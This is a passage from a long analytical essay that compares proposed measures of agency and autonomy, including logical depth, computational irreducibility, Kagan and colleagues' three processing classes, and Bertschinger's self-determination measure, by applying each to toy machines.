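The result also depends on how the investigator writes down a system's states. Suppose the thermostat with ten years of stored readings encrypted them with a short key but still switched the heating on and off at the same moments. The Kolmogorov complexity of its memory would rise by at most the length of the key and the encryption program. But the Lempel-Ziv estimate could rise to nearly the full size of the memory, because the encrypted readings would contain almost no repetition.

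Real recordings raise a similar problem even when nothing is encrypted. Someone who records nerve cells has to choose how long each time step lasts and how strong a signal counts as a 1. In the discussion after Bennett's talk, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann said that anyone interested in short descriptions must fix the language and the level of detail beforehand. We can therefore compare compression scores only between systems recorded in the same way.

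Dividing the states differently can hide depth completely. In an example from Bennett, one half of a memory holds coin tosses, and the other half holds the same tosses with a bit reversed wherever a deep string has a 1. Each half on its own is random and shallow, but comparing the halves quickly recovers the deep string, so the whole memory is deep.

### From strings to machines

A machine can produce a complicated output just by copying a complicated input. To avoid crediting the machine for this, an investigator can score the output relative to the input by considering only programs that are given the input. In Bennett's terms, an output is deep relative to an input if every nearly shortest program that computes the output from the input is slow.

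For the four toy machines, a million random input bits give these results:

| Machine | Complexity of the output alone | Complexity given the input | Depth given the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | about 1 million bits | very low | about 1 million steps |
| Parity machine | about 1 million bits | very low | about 1 million steps |
| Delay line | about 1 million bits | very low | about 1 million steps |
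| Coin flipper | about 1 million bits | about 1 million bits | about 1 million steps |

Kolmogorov complexity given the input wrongly ranks the coin flipper far above the other three machines. Depth removes that lead, as well as the delay line's large lead in statistical complexity. But all four machines have about the lowest depth possible for an output of this length, so we can't use depth to rank the parity machine above the copier.

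Depth does separate a Go program from the copier. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. A program that lists its network's weights can reproduce its choices quickly, but the list is very long. A much shorter program could contain the rules of Go and the training procedure, but it would have to repeat millions of training games. Unless a short and fast program exists, the network's choices over many positions are very deep.

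A single game would not show this. A player makes perhaps 120 moves, and each takes fewer than 9 bits to specify, so the full list takes about 1,000 bits. That is probably shorter than any program that contains the training procedure, which makes the record of one game shallow. Bennett says that depth becomes reasonably robust only for strings longer than a few thousand bits.

A larger problem is that AlphaGo Zero's depth comes from its training, so a printed list of its weights would be just as deep. Bennett intended this. He wanted to measure structure rather than function, because a fossil, a book or a dead body can be complex without doing anything. He argued that a beer-can tab probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer.

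Depth is therefore not sufficient for agency, and it is probably not necessary either. The rule "keep going while food increases, otherwise turn at random" describes much of how a bacterium swims. This rule is short and fast to run, yet the bacterium is an agent under the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues.

### The effort a system spends

The running time of the shortest program can differ from the amount of computation a system performs. The thermostat that simulates air currents may perform billions of operations before it switches the heating. But a short, fast program given the temperatures as input produces the same switching, so the simulation adds nothing to the depth of the behaviour. A manufacturer could likewise make a device count to a billion before every decision. This would raise any score based on the computation performed, but the shortest program would leave out the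 counting.

Bennett draws a similar distinction with old rocks. A rock may have aged for millions of years, but it is logically shallow if a computer can simulate the ageing quickly. Thermodynamic depth, a rival measure, depends on the history that actually took place. Bennett thinks it would be large for an igneous rock, because a lot of energy dissipated during the rock's history.

A system can also compute much less when it acts than the depth of its behaviour suggests. AlphaGo Zero's network evaluates a position quickly because most of the computation happened during training. Conversely, a chess program might calculate for an hour and then play a move that takes only a few bits to record, and those bits are shallow however much calculation the move required.

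Neither actual effort nor depth measures deliberation well, because effort includes waste and depth misses the work behind a single decision. A natural compromise is to count only unavoidable effort, which leads to the idea of computational irreducibility.

### Irreducibility as a basis for agency

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can predict what it will do much faster than running it. The term comes from Stephen Wolfram, who studied cellular automata. Azadi (2025) argues in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that genuine autonomy requires this kind of unpredictability.

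Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that its present input does not fully determine, if its internal logic contributes to its actions, and if it both senses and changes its environment. The argument then has three steps:

1. An autonomous system that can achieve arbitrary goals can act as a universal computer, using its environment as memory.
2. Some questions about a universal computer's future are undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers them correctly in every case. Whether the computer will ever stop is the standard example.
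3. Undecidability implies irreducibility, at least for some starting states.

The first step depends heavily on the phrase "arbitrary goals". A household thermostat with separate on and off temperatures meets all three conditions for autonomy, since it stores one bit, uses that bit to control the heating, and senses and warms the room. But it cannot act as a universal computer. A system that can achieve any goal can act as one, but only because imitating a universal computer is one of those goals.

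The last step also has a gap, because undecidability does not by itself rule out a shortcut for calculating a system's state at any chosen moment. Even with such a shortcut, someone might be unable to tell whether the system would ever stop, because they would have infinitely many moments to check.

Azadi also confuses program length with running time in the formal definition of irreducibility. The definition requires the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, given the input, to be roughly at least the number of steps the process takes. But the process is a program that turns the input into the output, so this complexity can never much exceed the program's length, however long the program runs. Rule 110, a cellular automaton that Azadi cites as irreducible, therefore fails the definition.

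Azadi makes a related mistake in claiming that the Kolmogorov complexity of an irreducible system's history grows in proportion to time, even when the starting state determines everything that follows. The rule, the starting state and the number of steps are enough to describe a million steps of such a system, and specifying that number takes about 20 bits. Steady growth requires a constant supply of randomness, which the coin flipper has and Rule 110 lacks.

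Logical depth would express the idea better, because it measures time. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explores the connection between depth and irreducibility. Azadi mentions depth only when noting that the framework needs better ways to distinguish types of irreducibility.

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) nevertheless adopts Azadi's requirement of steadily growing complexity. Kapelko notes that this requirement seems to conflict with rationality, because a perfect optimiser always makes the best choice. That makes it predictable, so on Azadi's account it would lack freedom. Kapelko replies that predicting an agent requires knowing its whole accumulated experience as well as its code.

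Kapelko then describes an ideal agent that combines curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity leads it to situations it predicts badly, and empowerment leads it to keep many reliable options open. The closer the goals implied by a system's behaviour are to the ideal agent's goals, the higher the system scores. Kapelko expects curiosity to produce Kolmogorov complexity and unpredictability, so the score does not measure them directly. Kapelko admits that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

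Even a sound proof that agents are irreducible would not show that irreducible systems are agents. Rule 110 can act as a universal computer, but it is only a row of cells following a fixed rule, with no goal and nothing that counts as success or failure for it. Bennett mentions other systems capable of universal computation that are even less likely to be agents, including a gas of hard spheres and a single particle in a suitably complicated box. He also points out that universality depends only on what a system is capable of computing, so a computer is universal even when it runs a trivial program.

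Azadi does not treat irreducibility as sufficient either. A robot controlled by an ordinary computer meets the three conditions for autonomy and can run any program that fits in its memory. Yet Azadi holds that artificial intelligence cannot have genuine agency, however complex it becomes. If so, something other than irreducibility must distinguish the robot from an animal.

People often predict agents without simulating them. This counts against the view that irreducibility is necessary for agency, which Azadi could still hold. Anyone can predict that a hungry person will eat the lunch in front of them, or that a good chess player will take an obvious checkmate. Their exact movements may be much harder to predict, but so is the exact path of a falling leaf. The test in *Agents and Devices* even does the opposite, counting a short description in terms of goals as evidence of agency.

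## Ranking systems as reactive, stateful or adaptive

A coin flipper is unpredictable and an optical fibre stores a great deal, yet neither does much with what it receives. One could therefore set amounts aside and rank systems by the kind of processing they do. Kagan and colleagues propose three classes:

- Class I systems are reactive. They turn their present input directly into an output and have no memory.
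- Class II systems are stateful. They have memory, but they combine past and present inputs under a rule that never changes.
- Class III systems are adaptive. Their own activity changes the rule.

A system belongs to the highest class of processing it contains, so an animal can be in Class III even though some of its reflexes are in Class I. Kagan and colleagues claim that Class III processing is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The ranking can therefore rule out agency in a system, but it cannot establish agency, let alone moral status.

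The three classes are meant to apply to any system, whatever it is made of, including cell cultures, electronics and software. Kagan works at Cortical Labs, which builds devices containing living nerve cells.

### The case against judging by behaviour

Kagan and colleagues start from mechanisms partly because some systems can mimic agency, and partly because they think behavioural definitions are circular. If people infer agency only from what a system does, behaviour itself becomes the mark of agency. Circumstances can also hide a capacity, as in their poker example. They argue that a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out the intended actions.

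Some simulated agents try to pass through as many different combinations of actions and states as possible, and they can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the first kind have more agency, because their drives are internal and leave them more choice.

This example gives little reason to look beyond behaviour. The two kinds of agent achieve similar results, but the exploring agents' behaviour varies much more, so an observer could tell the two apart without examining their internals. The case of the immobile body is a reason to record behaviour under more conditions. Only the mimic remains a problem for an observer who knows a system's full behaviour.

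### The equations

Let I be the input, R the output and ε random noise. A Class I system obeys

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

The gain α may drift over time, but not in response to the input. Anyone who knows the gain can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. Kagan and colleagues put simple reflexes, decision trees and on/off thermostats in this class. They also include Rube Goldberg machines, which do a simple job through a needlessly long chain of steps, because one could reverse those steps.

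A Class II system obeys

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

Here T is a fixed transformation that can filter the input, compare it with a threshold, or change it in some other irreversible way. Examples include electronic filters and "bang-bang" thermostats. Kagan and colleagues think the responses of people with blindsight may also belong here.

A Class III system obeys a pair of equations:

R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + ε(t)

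T(t + 1) = G(T(t), R(t))

The transformation can now change from one step to the next. After each output, a recipe G produces the next transformation from the current one and that output. Kagan and colleagues' examples include models of biological neural networks, recurrent neural networks, and Hebbian learning, in which a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active.

"On/off" and "bang-bang" are usually two names for the same kind of thermostat, but one is listed in Class I and the other in Class II. Perhaps the Class I device has a single switching temperature and the Class II device has separate temperatures for on and off, which requires memory. But even the simpler device does not fit the Class I equation, because the heating could be on whether the room is at 5 degrees or 15. The Class II equation also explicitly covers comparing an input with a threshold.

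The household thermostat with separate on and off temperatures also fits the Class III equations. Whether the heating is on determines which limit applies next, so each output sets the rule for the next step, which is all the equations require of G. The parity machine also fits, because it copies its next input after an output of 0 and reverses it after an output of 1.

| Machine | Needs memory | Latest output sets the next rule | Class under the equations |
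| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | no | no | I |
| Coin flipper | no | no | I, with a gain of 0 |
| Delay line | yes | no | II |
| Parity machine | yes | yes | III |
| Household thermostat | yes | yes | III |

The equations put the parity machine above the delay line, which counting causal states failed to do, but they also put the thermostat and the lamp with a pull cord in the highest class. Kagan and colleagues could reply that Class III is not sufficient for agency, but they introduced the ranking partly to explain why a thermostat is not an agent.

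### Three simulated devices

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class and compared how the three responded to the same kinds of signal.

The Class I device, a "thermostatic switch", multiplies its input by one of two fixed gains. A clock alternates between the gains at regular intervals, whatever the input is. This keeps the device within the definition of Class I but makes it a timer, whereas a real thermostat switches in response to temperature.

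For Class II, they used an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. An internal state η sets the resistance:

resistance = R_off (1 − η) + R_on η

R_off is the highest resistance and R_on the lowest. The input is a voltage, and the output is the current, which equals the voltage divided by the resistance. The current drives η, which decays towards zero without input. Kagan and colleagues count this as a fixed transformation because the law and its parameters stay the same while η changes.

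The Class III device adds two slow adjustments to the memristor, modelled on the way sensory receptors adapt. The voltage that reaches the memristor is

V(t) = A(t) u(t) + b(t)

where u is the external signal, A a gain and b a bias. The device keeps running averages of its internal activity. It changes A when the variability of that activity differs from a preset target, and b when the mean does. It receives no reward and does not learn in the usual sense.

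In one of three comparisons in the simulations, Kagan and colleagues applied a smooth, repeating wave and plotted output against input. A closed loop in such a plot indicates memory, because the output for a given input depends on whether the input is rising or falling.

They also applied a wave that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. They fitted a straight line to the relation between input and output in overlapping four-second windows. The line's slope estimates the device's gain, and its height estimates the baseline around which the output varies.

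Finally, they applied a signal that jumped between positive and negative values, and measured how long after each jump the output changed sign.

| Measurement | Thermostatic switch | Ideal memristor | Adaptive memristor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output plotted against input | two fixed lines | a loop that repeats | a loop that gradually shifts |
| Gain | constant | settles to a constant | falls at first, then rises as the input speeds up |
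| Baseline | nearly constant | nearly constant | drifts up, then declines |
| Delay at sign changes | none | small and constant | small and growing |

The three devices differed as expected, but testing one device from each class cannot show that the tests identify the class, because other systems could produce the same results for different reasons.

A changing gain doesn't show that the system itself changed its response. The Class I equation allows outside influences to make the gain drift, so an amplifier slowly warming in the sun could have a drifting gain, just like the adaptive memristor.

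The speeding-up wave creates a further problem, because many fixed devices respond differently to fast and slow signals. A low-pass filter, one of Kagan and colleagues' Class II examples, lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones. The fitted gain of a filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds would fall from about 1 at the start of the test to about 1/40 at the end, although the filter does not adapt.

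The delay at sign changes may be an artefact of how it was measured. In the published equations, the memristor's current is the voltage divided by a positive resistance, so current and voltage change sign at the same instant. In the adaptive memristor, the current also changes sign together with the external signal unless the bias outweighs that signal. Kagan and colleagues estimated when the output crossed zero by drawing a straight line between neighbouring data points. As the bias grows, this method would produce a small apparent delay that also grows. The test therefore probably detects the change in baseline a second time.

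Kagan and colleagues call the hierarchy quantifiable in their title, but they say that they do not seek to quantify adaptivity precisely, and that a loop does not show how much a device remembers. So far the hierarchy consists of three labels and some qualitative signs. The tests use only inputs and outputs, so a mimic that reproduced the adaptive memristor's outputs would pass all of them, even though mimicry was a main reason for looking at mechanisms.

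### A changing rule or a larger state?

Better tests would not remove a more basic difficulty. Any rule that changes according to a fixed recipe is equivalent to a fixed rule with a larger state. To see this, write down the current transformation T(t) as a list of numbers and call the list S(t). The Class III equations, leaving out the noise, become

R(t) = F(S(t), I(t))

S(t + 1) = G(S(t), R(t))

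F applies the transformation that S describes to the input. Neither F nor G changes, so the system now has a memory and a fixed rule. It therefore belongs in Class II, even though its outputs are the same as before.

The ideal memristor has one changing quantity, η, while the adaptive version has six (η, the gain, the bias and three running averages). But the equations that govern these six never change. Kagan and colleagues put the ideal memristor in Class II because its law and parameters are fixed, and by the same argument the adaptive one would belong there too.

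Someone could also reverse the argument to put the ideal memristor in Class III. Its output current alters η, which alters how the memristor transforms the next voltage, and they could call this a change of rule.

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby asked in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (Ashby, 1947) whether a machine could be fully determinate and still reorganise itself, as the nervous system seems to do. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962), he denied that any machine could change its own organisation. According to the biographical page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, he argued that a system's organisation is the rule that takes its present state to its next state. If that rule seems to depend on the state, then the real rule is a different one, which doesn't change. An outside input could change the rule, but then the system would not be changing itself.

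In Ashby's homeostat, for example, a higher level of the machine randomly resets the connections in the lower level whenever certain variables leave their safe range. If the system's boundary includes only the lower level, something outside the system changes its rule. If the boundary includes both levels, the system has one fixed rule, and resetting the connections is part of it.

Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks in Class III. Such a network feeds some of its activity back into itself, so it carries a state from one step to the next. But developers often freeze its weights, the strengths of its connections, once training is over. From then on, its activity changes while the rule that produces the activity stays the same, which puts the network in Class II by Kagan and colleagues' own definition.

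A network's weights change during training, usually because a separate program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights. The network's class then depends on whether that program counts as part of the system. Hebbian learning is a clearer case, because the network's own activity changes its weights. However, a large enough frozen network could closely imitate a Hebbian one by storing the changing weights as activity, and the two would belong to different classes even though they adapt equally well.

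### Can speed separate state from rule?

The best reply is that rules change more slowly than states. Engineers who design adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings, already use this distinction. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (1989) calls it natural to separate a system's states from the parameters of the process, because the parameters typically change more slowly. Lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, also titled *Adaptive Control*, show an adaptive controller as two loops, one for ordinary feedback and one for adjusting the parameters.

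This reply fixes much of the ranking. The thermostat, the parity machine and the ideal memristor each have only one changing quantity, so they have no slower one that could count as a rule, and all three would be in Class II. The adaptive memristor would stay in Class III, since its gain and bias change much more slowly than η. An investigator with access to the mechanism could measure these speeds.

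However, speed comes in degrees, and engineers separate states from parameters mainly because it simplifies their calculations. Åström mentions a process with two states and four unknown parameters. Adjusting the controller requires four more quantities, so one set of equations with ten variables describes the whole system. Bernhardsson and Åström also describe dual control, in which a controller acts partly to learn about the process. This approach combines states and parameters into a "hyperstate" and no longer distinguishes between them.

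Using speed to identify adaptive systems would also include systems that merely wear out. A torch drains its battery by shining, so its past output slowly changes how brightly it responds to the switch. The torch's own activity causes this slow change of rule, but nobody would call it a step towards agency.

Another reply is that states and rules are physically distinct. In a brain, for example, the strength of a connection between nerve cells is distinct from the cells' activity. This fits Kagan and colleagues' emphasis on mechanisms, though they would need to test the system's internal workings. The distinction does not hold for every system, because an ordinary computer keeps its programs and data in the same memory.

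One could also accept that the distinction depends on how the system is described. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) say that an agent must respond to a stimulus by changing its state, be able to change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. They apply these conditions at a chosen "level of abstraction", which is a set of observable features. A system can then be adaptive at one level and not at another, and rewriting its equations only changes the level. Kagan and colleagues cannot easily accept this because they object to frame-dependent agency.

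Speed is probably the most useful criterion of the three, but it weakens the claim that Class III is necessary. A person who catches a falling cup acts within a second, and the connections in their brain may hardly change in that time. If catching the cup is still the act of an agent, then not every action requires Class III processing. At most, an agent must be capable of it over a longer period.

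### Ranking by what guides the change

The torch example suggests that a ranking should depend on whether a change makes the system better at anything. Daniel Dennett ranked creatures roughly in this way. In his scheme, natural selection fixes the behaviour of Darwinian creatures, while Skinnerian creatures learn from reward and punishment. Popperian creatures try out actions in their imagination before they act, and Gregorian creatures also use tools for thinking, such as language, from their culture.

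A longer ladder, inspired by Dennett, ranks algorithms by what guides their behaviour:

| Level | The system does what ... |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | worked for its ancestors |
| 2 | worked for it in the past |
| 3 | worked for similar systems in similar situations |
| 4 | worked when it imagined various plans |
| 5 | follows from ways of thinking that have worked for it |
| 6 | follows from ways of thinking that worked for others, or that it predicts will work |

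At level 4, a system imagines the consequences of its options using a fixed procedure. At level 5, it also learns how many options to consider and how long to spend on each. Systems at higher levels need more computation but can handle more varied situations.

Level 1 includes everything with a fixed response to its inputs, so it covers much of Classes I and II. The other levels all involve learning, which Kagan and colleagues treat as a possible extension of Class III. The ladder therefore distinguishes between kinds of learning system, which their hierarchy does not. The torch and the adaptive memristor would both be at level 1, since neither changes in response to success.

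The rewriting objection is also weaker here. A rat that received food for pressing a lever will press it more often, and the reward has this effect whether an investigator calls the trace it leaves a state or part of a rule.

The ranking is imprecise and has no unit of measurement. One can reasonably dispute whether most human thinking reaches level 6 or only level 4 or 5. Level 6 may be two levels, because copying someone's way of thinking seems easier than improving one's own by imagining how it would perform. The abilities also don't always come in this order. A chess program can plan many moves ahead using rules its programmers supplied, without ever having learned from a reward or another player.

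### Counting levels of internal control

In *Agency as Internal Control*, the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea instead rank systems by their structure. They begin with goal-directed behaviour, which they think requires a large "field" that guides a smaller thing within it. For example, a dung beetle that has collected its dung walks away from the pile in a straight line, guided by polarised light from the sky. It can start from anywhere around the pile, and it returns to its course after an obstacle. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way.

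A system has agency to the extent that it contains both a guiding field and the thing that field guides, so being goal-directed is not enough. Babcock and McShea regard even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom, but the rock has practically no agency because no part of it guides any other part.

They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A current is carrying one out to sea, while the other is swimming away from some noisy children. In the second swimmer, a large pattern of brain activity that corresponds to wanting quiet guides a smaller motor centre, which guides the muscles. Both swimmers move in the same direction, but only the second is directing the movement.

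The degree of agency depends on how many levels of guidance a system contains and how many separate hierarchies it runs in parallel. A hurricane has a little agency, since its rotating winds guide the eye and the wall of cloud around it. A bacterium has some too, because it controls its flagellum, the tail it swims with. A beetle, which has separate systems for steering by the sky, avoiding obstacles and following smells, has many more levels, and humans have the most.

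Babcock and McShea therefore count relations of control between nested parts, not stored bits, steps of computation or changes of rule. The four toy machines have no score on this account, because they are defined only by their behaviour. A copier could be a plain wire or an elaborate hierarchy of relays, and the two could score differently.

They describe the link between nesting and agency as a rule of thumb, since a deeply nested system may still control itself badly. They also don't say how to decide where one level ends and the next begins. This matters because their definition of control is easy to meet. Following Dennett, who attributes the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, they hold that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. Suppose an order passes unchanged from a general through ten ranks to a soldier. By this definition, every rank controls the one below it,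 but the ten ranks add nothing to the general's decision. A useful count would have to leave out levels that only pass a signal on.

On their account, guidance from outside reduces agency, so, surprisingly, a bacterium that swims towards food has less agency than one that wanders where there is no food to follow. Likewise, a beetle with a shield over its head has more agency than one that can see the sky. Babcock and McShea accept this. They think that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency, and point out that the wandering bacterium will starve.

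This is hard to reconcile with the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues, for whom swimming towards food is a standard example of agency. It makes more sense if agency means control of oneself by oneself, since the shielded beetle's movements depend less on its surroundings. But independence from the environment does not guarantee such control. The coin flipper ignores its input completely, and it has no more control over its coin than a person has over thrown dice.

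## Measuring how far a system determines its own next state

To distinguish self-control from mere independence, an investigator must check both whether the environment leaves a system's next state open and whether the system's own past then determines it. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues tentatively proposed a measure that combines the two in *Autonomy* (2008). They call a system autonomous if it determines itself and is not driven by its surroundings.

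This kind of autonomy is self-determination, the extent to which a system's next state depends on its own past rather than on the environment. It requires neither self-government nor a metabolism. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) cites Margaret Boden's distinction between how far internal mechanisms shape a system's responses, whether the system produced those mechanisms, and whether it can modify them from within. The measure covers only the first of these.

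### The measure

Suppose an investigator has a long record of a system and its environment and wants to predict the system's next state. At first, the investigator may look only at the last m states of the environment. Some uncertainty usually remains. The investigator then also learns the system's own previous state, and the uncertainty may fall. The size of the fall is the score, A_m:

A_m = H( V(t) | E(t − 1), …, E(t − m) ) − H( V(t) | V(t − 1), E(t − 1), …, E(t − m) )

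V(t) and E(t) are the states of the system and the environment at step t. A_m is the conditional mutual information between two consecutive states of the system, given the recent history of the environment.

If the environment's recent history fixes the system's next state, the first term is 0, so the score is 0. If the next state is random, knowing the previous state doesn't help predict it, so the two terms are equal and the score is 0. A system scores high only if the environment's recent history leaves its next state uncertain and its own previous state reduces that uncertainty.

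In a deterministic system, the second term is always 0, because the previous state and the latest input fix the next state. The score therefore equals the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the environment's history is known.

For the toy machines, the environment's state is the input bit. Let m be 4. The copier and the coin flipper carry no internal state, so there is nothing to predict and both score 0. The last four inputs do not reveal whether the parity machine's earlier count was odd or even, so it scores 1 bit. The delay line stores 20 bits, and the last four inputs reveal four of them, so it scores 16 bits.

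### Predictive information, flow and closure

*Predictive information* is the mutual information between a system's consecutive states, ignoring the environment. The delay line keeps 19 of its 20 bits at each step, so it scores 19 bits. The parity machine scores 0 because its state is equally likely to stay the same or flip when the input is unknown.

*Information flow* runs the other way. It is the amount that the environment's current state adds to a prediction of the system's next state when the system's current state is already known:

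J = I( V(t + 1); E(t) | V(t) )

The parity machine and the delay line each have a flow of 1 bit, because both take in one new bit at every step. A system with no flow is *informationally closed*. A sealed box is informationally closed only because it does not interact with its surroundings.

A tide clock is also closed, but its dial carries a lot of information about the sea. Someone who knows what the dial showed an hour ago can predict its current reading without looking at the water. To capture such cases, Bertschinger and the same three co-authors had earlier defined *non-trivial informational closure*. It is the information that a system's state carries about the environment's last m states, minus what remains of this information once the system's previous state is known. It also equals the predictive information minus A_m.

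| Machine | A_4 | Predictive information | Information flow | Non-trivial closure, m = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity machine | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Delay line | 16 bits | 19 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Coin flipper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The information flow into the copier is zero, even though its input determines everything it does, because these quantities describe internal states and the copier has none. Albantakis treats a system's output units as part of the system. If we did the same, the copier's flow would be 1 bit, but its A_4 would still be 0.

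Closure is meant to capture how well a system models its environment, whatever form the model takes. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) examines it in a clear case of modelling, a learner that updates its estimate of the probabilities behind a series of independent random events. Comparing a learner with the delay line suggests that closure depends more on storage than on learning. A learner that counts heads has a closure of about 3.4 bits after 100 tosses of a fair coin, if the whole record is taken into account. The delay line has a closure of 19 bits when m is 20, although it holds only a copy of some old tosses and the learner has a good estimate of the coin's bias. Albantakis also warns that a system can have high closure and still receive a large flow from its environment.

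### Why closure can be negative

The parity machine's closure is −1 bit. An amount of information cannot normally be negative, but closure is the information the environment provides about the system's next state minus the information it provides once the system's past is known. As with the two coins and the card, the machine's latest input provides no information about its next state by itself, but determines it completely once the previous state is known. The first amount is therefore 0 bits and the second is 1 bit.

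*Partial information decomposition* describes what happened here. It splits the information that two sources carry about a third variable into four parts: what only the first source supplies, what only the second supplies, what either could supply, and what emerges only when both are known. Researchers call these the two *unique* parts, the *shared* part and the *synergistic* part. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, applied the split to a system's previous state and the environment's latest state, and obtained:

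- A_1 = unique to the system + synergistic
- predictive information = unique to the system + shared
- closure = shared − synergistic

(They write A_0 for what Albantakis calls A_1, because they start counting the environment's states from zero.)

In the parity machine, the only information about the next state is one synergistic bit, which counts towards A_1, adds nothing to predictive information and makes closure negative. In the delay line, the system alone supplies 19 bits of its next state, the environment alone supplies one, and no information is shared or synergistic.

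Bertschinger and colleagues regarded synergy as an unsolved problem because it can't be attributed to the system or the environment alone. Ingel and colleagues lean towards leaving it out and measuring autonomy by the system's unique information, but they consider the question open. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to calculate the four parts.

Leaving synergy out would be a mistake if the aim is to measure agency, because the parity machine would drop to 0 while the delay line kept 19 bits. Synergy sets the parity machine apart, and an animal depends on it when judging a sound by what happened the last time it heard that sound. But attributing synergy to the system alone overstates the system's contribution, because the parity machine could not have reached its next state without the input.

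### Stored inputs

The delay line's 16 bits are all old inputs, and they count as its own only because the investigator's record covers just four steps. The score falls to 10 bits when m is 10 and to 0 when m is 20. The kilometres of optical fibre described earlier would keep a positive score until the record covered about a million steps.

Lengthening the record soon becomes impractical because the number of possible histories doubles with each step. To remove a memory of 20 random bits, an investigator would have to estimate probabilities for about a million histories.

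If that were possible, the ranking would improve. The parity machine would rank above the delay line, as would the lamp with a pull cord, because the parity machine keeps its 1 bit however large m is, as long as the record omits at least one earlier input. But if the record went back to the first step, the parity machine would also score 0, because its starting state is known and the inputs determine everything after that. The same is true of every deterministic machine with a known starting state, so such machines determine their own next state only relative to a limited record.

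A defender can reply that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings. An animal that walks back to a spring it found last week is responding to something it can no longer see or smell, and in that sense its current location doesn't control it. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also titled *Autonomy*, found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. Rosslenbroich (2009), in *The theory of increasing autonomy in evolution*, proposes a biological version of the idea, that major evolutionary innovations typically made organisms more autonomous by freeing them from their environment.

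The reply works for the animal, because last week's discovery changes how it responds to today's landscape. It works much less well for the delay line, whose stored bits never affect how it handles a new bit. The reply also makes m a matter of choice, since m now sets how old an influence must be before it stops counting as external, and investigators may reasonably choose different values.

A_m also counts memory that affects nothing. The thermostat that stores ten years of readings would get a very high score unless m covered all ten years. *Memory Lens* (2016) avoids this by defining an agent's memory as its ability to use past observations to inform future actions, and by estimating it from behaviour without assuming a particular mechanism. An unused archive therefore adds nothing to the estimate. Like the counts of required states, this estimate depends on what the behaviour requires,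 whereas A_m depends on the states the system actually has.

### Remembered noise

Random events inside a system cause a different problem, which a longer record doesn't solve. Suppose a coin flipper stores its last two tosses, replacing the older one with a fresh toss at each step. One of the two stored bits carries over, so knowing the previous state removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the next. The coin flipper therefore scores 1 bit for every m, the same as the parity machine. If it stored only its last toss, it would score 0, because a fresh toss would replace its whole state at each step. A coin flipper that stored 1,001 tosses would score 1,000 bits.

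The environment's history cannot remove these bits, because the coin is inside the machine. If the investigator drew the boundary so that the coin lay outside, the score would fall to 0 as soon as m reached 2, even though nothing about the machine had changed.

A_m measures only whether something inside the system persists, so keeping the result of a coin toss, acting on that result and reaching a decision by careful thought can all score the same. Someone might defend the score with the example of a person who tosses a coin to choose a holiday and then carries out the plan, because their own earlier state now determines where they go, rather than their surroundings. The person does seem to deserve credit, but for carrying out the plan rather than for remembering the result.

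The extreme case is a machine that tosses its coin once and keeps the result forever. The previous state removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the next when measured across a large collection of such machines. But the state never varies within a single machine's record, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the score is 0. Investigators therefore have to say whether a score describes one system's history or a population of possible starting points.

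In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt studied systems whose states vary continuously and in which two variables determine a third without any randomness. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite for a wide class of these systems. A_m is a quantity of this type, so for these systems it could show whether there is self-determination but not how much. Bian and Bollt propose dividing the range of values into discrete bins, which makes the amount finite, but it may then depend on the size of the bins.

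### Systems that act on their surroundings

A_m also assumes that influence runs from the environment to the system. Agents act on their environment, which can make the score misleadingly low. For example, a machine might hold one bit, never change it, and write it on a wall at every step. Anyone who reads the wall already knows the machine's state, so learning the machine's previous state adds nothing and A_m is 0, even though the wall had no influence on the machine.

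Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommend A_m for a system that cannot influence its environment, and predictive information alone, without the environment's history, for a system that fully controls its environment. Most agents lie between these cases, and there one cannot tell from the record whether the system or the environment caused a correlation between the two. They also define a causal version of the measure for when the structure of the interaction is known.

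### Scores for learning agents

Ingel and colleagues studied how these quantities change as an artificial agent learns. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain rewards, and paused the learning for each measurement.

In one experiment, the agent moved around a five-by-five grid and collected food that appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for each move. The food could vanish before the agent got there. If the chance of this was 4% per step, the best policy was to go after the food every time. If it was 10%, the best policy was to go only when the food was close.

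This agent had no obvious internal state, so Ingel and colleagues had to define one. They first tried the agent's location, but the results were hard to interpret, so they instead used the set of corners the agent was heading for as a stand-in for its intention.

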